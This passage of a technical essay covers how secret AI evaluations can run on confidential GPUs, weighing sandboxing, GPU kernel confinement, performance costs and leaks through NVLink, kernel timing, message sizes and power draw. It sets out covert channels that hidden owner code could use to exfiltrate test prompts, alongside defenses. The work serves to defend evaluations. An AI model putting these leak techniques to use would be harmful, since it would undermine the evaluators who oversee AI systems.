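The first and third of these are what an evaluator fears most from a hostile owner. NVIDIA suggests that the parties can agree on signed software, logging rules and permitted network connections instead of reading all of each other's source code. Those rules still have to be enforced inside the machine, which Continuum does with the sandbox and the proxy.

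Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat such enforcement as optional. They would like data owners to be able to check that the inference system doesn't save, copy or log their data. Without such a check, they write, the data owner has to trust the model owner as well as the cloud company.

### Models that need several GPUs

Continuum's example used one GPU, but large models need many. A model with 744 billion parameters takes up 744 GB at one byte per parameter. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so the model needs at least six of them, not counting space for stored results.

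In 2025, Privatemode was limited to a single H100. According to Meta, Edgeless Systems fitted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model onto it by compressing each parameter to four bits, which reduces the weights from 140 GB (at two bytes per parameter) to 35 GB. Edgeless Systems' *Prepare a bare-metal instance* now lists boards with eight H100, H200 or B200 GPUs as supported hardware for Contrast.

The GPUs on these boards exchange data over direct links called NVLink. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the security of such links out of their analysis. On H100 and H200 boards, confidential mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not traffic on the links, so the data owner has to rely on one virtual machine controlling all the GPUs and the switches between them. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs can encrypt traffic on the links too.

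The owner's code can use the links between GPUs even if they are encrypted. Once a process has connected its GPUs, a GPU kernel on one can read and write memory on another. If the owner kept control of even one of the eight GPUs, hidden code could copy the whole test to it. An evaluator should therefore treat the whole board as a single GPU, give it to one server and reset every GPU afterwards.

A model that needs several machines breaks Continuum's rule, because the server has to send data over a network. Trusted software would then have to encrypt this traffic and deliver it only to the other approved machines. It would also have to hide the size and timing of messages, as Chiron did.

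### Ways to confine GPU kernels

The simplest approach is to give one server the whole GPU and reset it after the run. The owner doesn't have to reveal or rewrite anything, and the GPU kernels run at full speed. Google Cloud recommends against time-sharing a GPU between sandboxes because they are not fully isolated from each other. After a reset, the server has to reload the weights, which takes about two and a half minutes for 744 GB at 5 GB per second. This is a small delay for one test, but a reset after each of 1,000 prompts would add about 41 hours. Without a reset between prompts, the evaluator would have to trust the server not to keep data from earlier ones. Ryoan's resets were meant to avoid relying on that trust.

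A second approach rewrites the GPU kernels to keep them inside a permitted region. Guardian, a research system from 2024, does this for programs that share an NVIDIA GPU. It works on PTX, an intermediate language that GPU kernels pass through before they become machine code, so the owner doesn't have to hand over the source. Before each memory access, Guardian adds instructions that force the address into the program's own partition. One way to do this is

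safe address = base + (address mod size)

If a 16 GB partition starts at 32 GB, an attempt to access address 70 GB would go to 32 + (70 mod 16) = 38 GB, inside the partition. Native Client trims addresses in a similar way. Guardian slowed machine-learning programs by 4% to 12%, with an average of 9%. Honeycomb's checks add less overhead but work on only one AMD card.

Guardian would protect an evaluation less than these figures suggest. Bounds checks can stop a GPU kernel from reaching another program, a second GPU or memory shared with the CPU. But the GPU kernel needs the prompts, so both have to be in the same partition, and the checks cannot stop it from encoding the prompts in its running time. Trusted software would also have to add the checks inside the enclave.

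A third approach removes secret GPU kernels. The owner supplies a computation graph, which lists standard operations and the order in which to apply them, in a format such as ONNX. Public software inside the enclave turns the graph into GPU kernels. Chiron did this with Theano, and the generic loader from Pattern Labs and Anthropic follows the same principle. The evaluator reads the public software, while the graph stays encrypted outside the enclave. The software has to refuse custom operations, because these could contain secret GPU kernels.

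The owner gives up any speed advantage its handwritten GPU kernels had over public ones, and may also have to reveal a few facts about the model. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, point out that even the size of the weights or of the serving code can be highly sensitive. A host could estimate the size of the weights from how much data the enclave loads.

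A declared graph also helps limit leaks through timing. If the graph has a fixed number of operations and no branches, its matrix multiplications take the same steps whatever the prompt contains. The software could reject loops and branches that depend on the data. That would exclude some efficient models that send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, because the work on each GPU then depends on the text.

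The fourth approach is to let a WebAssembly module use the GPU through a restricted interface. There are two main candidates:

- **WebGPU** lets web pages run their own GPU programs. These programs cannot use arbitrary memory addresses. They work on named buffers that the page has attached, and the browser checks the program and contains out-of-range accesses. WebLLM, which runs language models in a browser, reached up to 80% of the speed of native software on the same device.
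- **WASI-NN** is a neural-network interface for WebAssembly. The module passes a model and its inputs to the runtime, asks it to compute, and collects the outputs. The runtime's own machine-learning library does the GPU work, so this amounts to a declared graph with a sandbox around the remaining code.

WebGPU would let owners keep their GPU programs secret, but they would have to rewrite them in its language and lose access to some of NVIDIA's specialised features. WebGPU is also hard to run inside gVisor, because Google Cloud's version of gVisor supports only CUDA programs and WebGPU on Linux normally uses a different interface, Vulkan.

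| Approach | Slowdown | What the owner must change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server per GPU, reset afterwards | None during the run | Nothing | Doesn't restrict GPU kernels during the run |
| Bounds checks added by Guardian | 4–12% | Supply GPU kernels as PTX | The prompts are inside the permitted region |
| Declared graph and public software | The loss of any handwritten speed-ups | Express the model in standard operations | The evaluator must trust a large public compiler |
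| WebGPU | At least 20% in WebLLM's tests | Rewrite the GPU kernels | Limited access to server GPU features |
| WASI-NN | Depends on the runtime's library | Use a supported model format | The same as for a declared graph |

The first approach, with a sandbox around the CPU code, is probably the most practical choice today for secret GPU kernels. The declared graph gives stronger protection, since it removes the unread GPU kernels and much of their timing channel, but only some owners could accept it. Neither approach makes NVIDIA's driver safe, but a declared graph reduces the risk because public software issues the GPU calls, so hidden code no longer needs access to the driver.

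### What it costs to protect GPU work

In measurements from 2026, the slowdown from confidential mode depended heavily on how the server sent work to the GPU. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200s with the mode on and off. McCann-Sayles and Verma, of the enclave company Tinfoil, reported that confidential mode slowed the model by 6.7% when vLLM worked normally and by 33.4% when it sent every GPU operation separately.

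Producing one token takes hundreds of GPU operations. vLLM normally records the whole sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction for each token. In confidential mode, the GPU computes at nearly full speed, but every exchange with the CPU must be encrypted. If the server sends the operations one at a time, it has to encrypt hundreds of exchanges per token.

The separate operations were necessary because the evaluators wanted to look inside the model. They used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies out a model's internal values with small pieces of Python. A recording skips that Python code, so vLLM has to turn recording off. Another set of measurements, on a different model, separates the effect of the tool from the effect of the slower mode:

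| Set-up | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded operations | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Separate operations | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Separate operations with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Confidential mode added 0.049 seconds with recorded operations and 0.525 seconds with separate ones, nearly eleven times as much. The tool made little difference. Separate operations were also about 3.6 times as slow as recorded ones before any encryption, so the percentages understate the total slowdown. Switching to separate operations and turning on confidential mode together raised the time from 0.445 to 2.114 seconds.

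A guard that inspected each GPU operation as the server issued it would prevent the server from replaying a recording, and this would probably slow the server far more than the inspection itself. It would be better to inspect the sequence once, when vLLM records it, and then allow only exact replays. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest a similar compromise for vllm-lens, which could record every layer of the model except those the evaluator wants to examine.

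Other measurements vary with the workload. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports under 1% extra delay on an H100 for a model with 32 billion parameters and inputs of about 8,000 tokens. Long inputs keep the GPU computing for longer between exchanges with the CPU. At the other extreme, an earlier study measured slowdowns of 21% to 30% on H100s at fixed request rates.

None of these figures includes gVisor's overhead. Perot expected it to be small, because loading work onto the GPU takes few system calls and the data then moves through shared memory. A server that constantly opens files or exchanges messages between processes would slow down more. Continuum's design would have the overhead of both confidential mode and the sandbox, but on a large model confidential mode probably adds more.

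### Timing leaks from GPUs and language models

Encryption doesn't hide when a GPU kernel starts and stops. In 2020 Hunt, who had led the work on Ryoan, showed with colleagues that an attacker could classify images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, by watching only the timing of GPU kernels. The program they attacked wasn't written to leak data. Secret code could leak much more by deliberately varying the timing of its kernels.

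The team's remedy, Telekine, sends commands and data to the GPU in a steady stream that doesn't depend on the secret. Software on a trusted machine does the work that depends on the secret. Training image-recognition models took 10% to 22% longer than on an unprotected local GPU, and graph algorithms took 18% to 41% longer. The design would need to change for an evaluation, because Telekine assumes that the user trusts the program that issues the commands. A public program could issue them instead if the owner declared the GPU work in advance.

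Language models also leak information because they produce text one token at a time. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues recorded the encrypted traffic of chat services that sent each token separately. The size of each message revealed the token's length. From the sequence of lengths, a language model reconstructed 29% of the answers and identified the topic of 55%. An observer can often guess a question from its answer.

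Commercial services still leave some of this visible. Cohere runs an encrypted service that also relies on confidential GPUs, and its *Security Model* acknowledges that an observer can see the timing and size of messages and which model the user calls. Continuum's proxy encrypts answers, but the design Edgeless Systems describes doesn't pad them or release them at fixed times. gVisor doesn't help either, because its developers leave defenses against hardware side channels to the operating system and the processor.

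The proxy would be a good place to fix this, because it is outside the sandbox and the owner's code cannot change it. It could pad all of a test's answers and send them as one message at a fixed time. This arrangement reduces Ryoan's log₂(n) limit to zero.

An owner who hosts the machine could still watch its electricity use. Each H200 on an eight-GPU board can draw up to 700 watts, so hidden code that alternates between heavy work and idling could change the board's consumption by several kilowatts. At one bit per second, it could send 3,600 bits in an hour, enough for about four 100-character prompts. Confidential mode doesn't prevent this, and neither the proxy nor the sandbox can distinguish a pause used as a signal from an ordinary one. The evaluator could avoid the leak by having a third party host the machine and keep the power readings from the owner.
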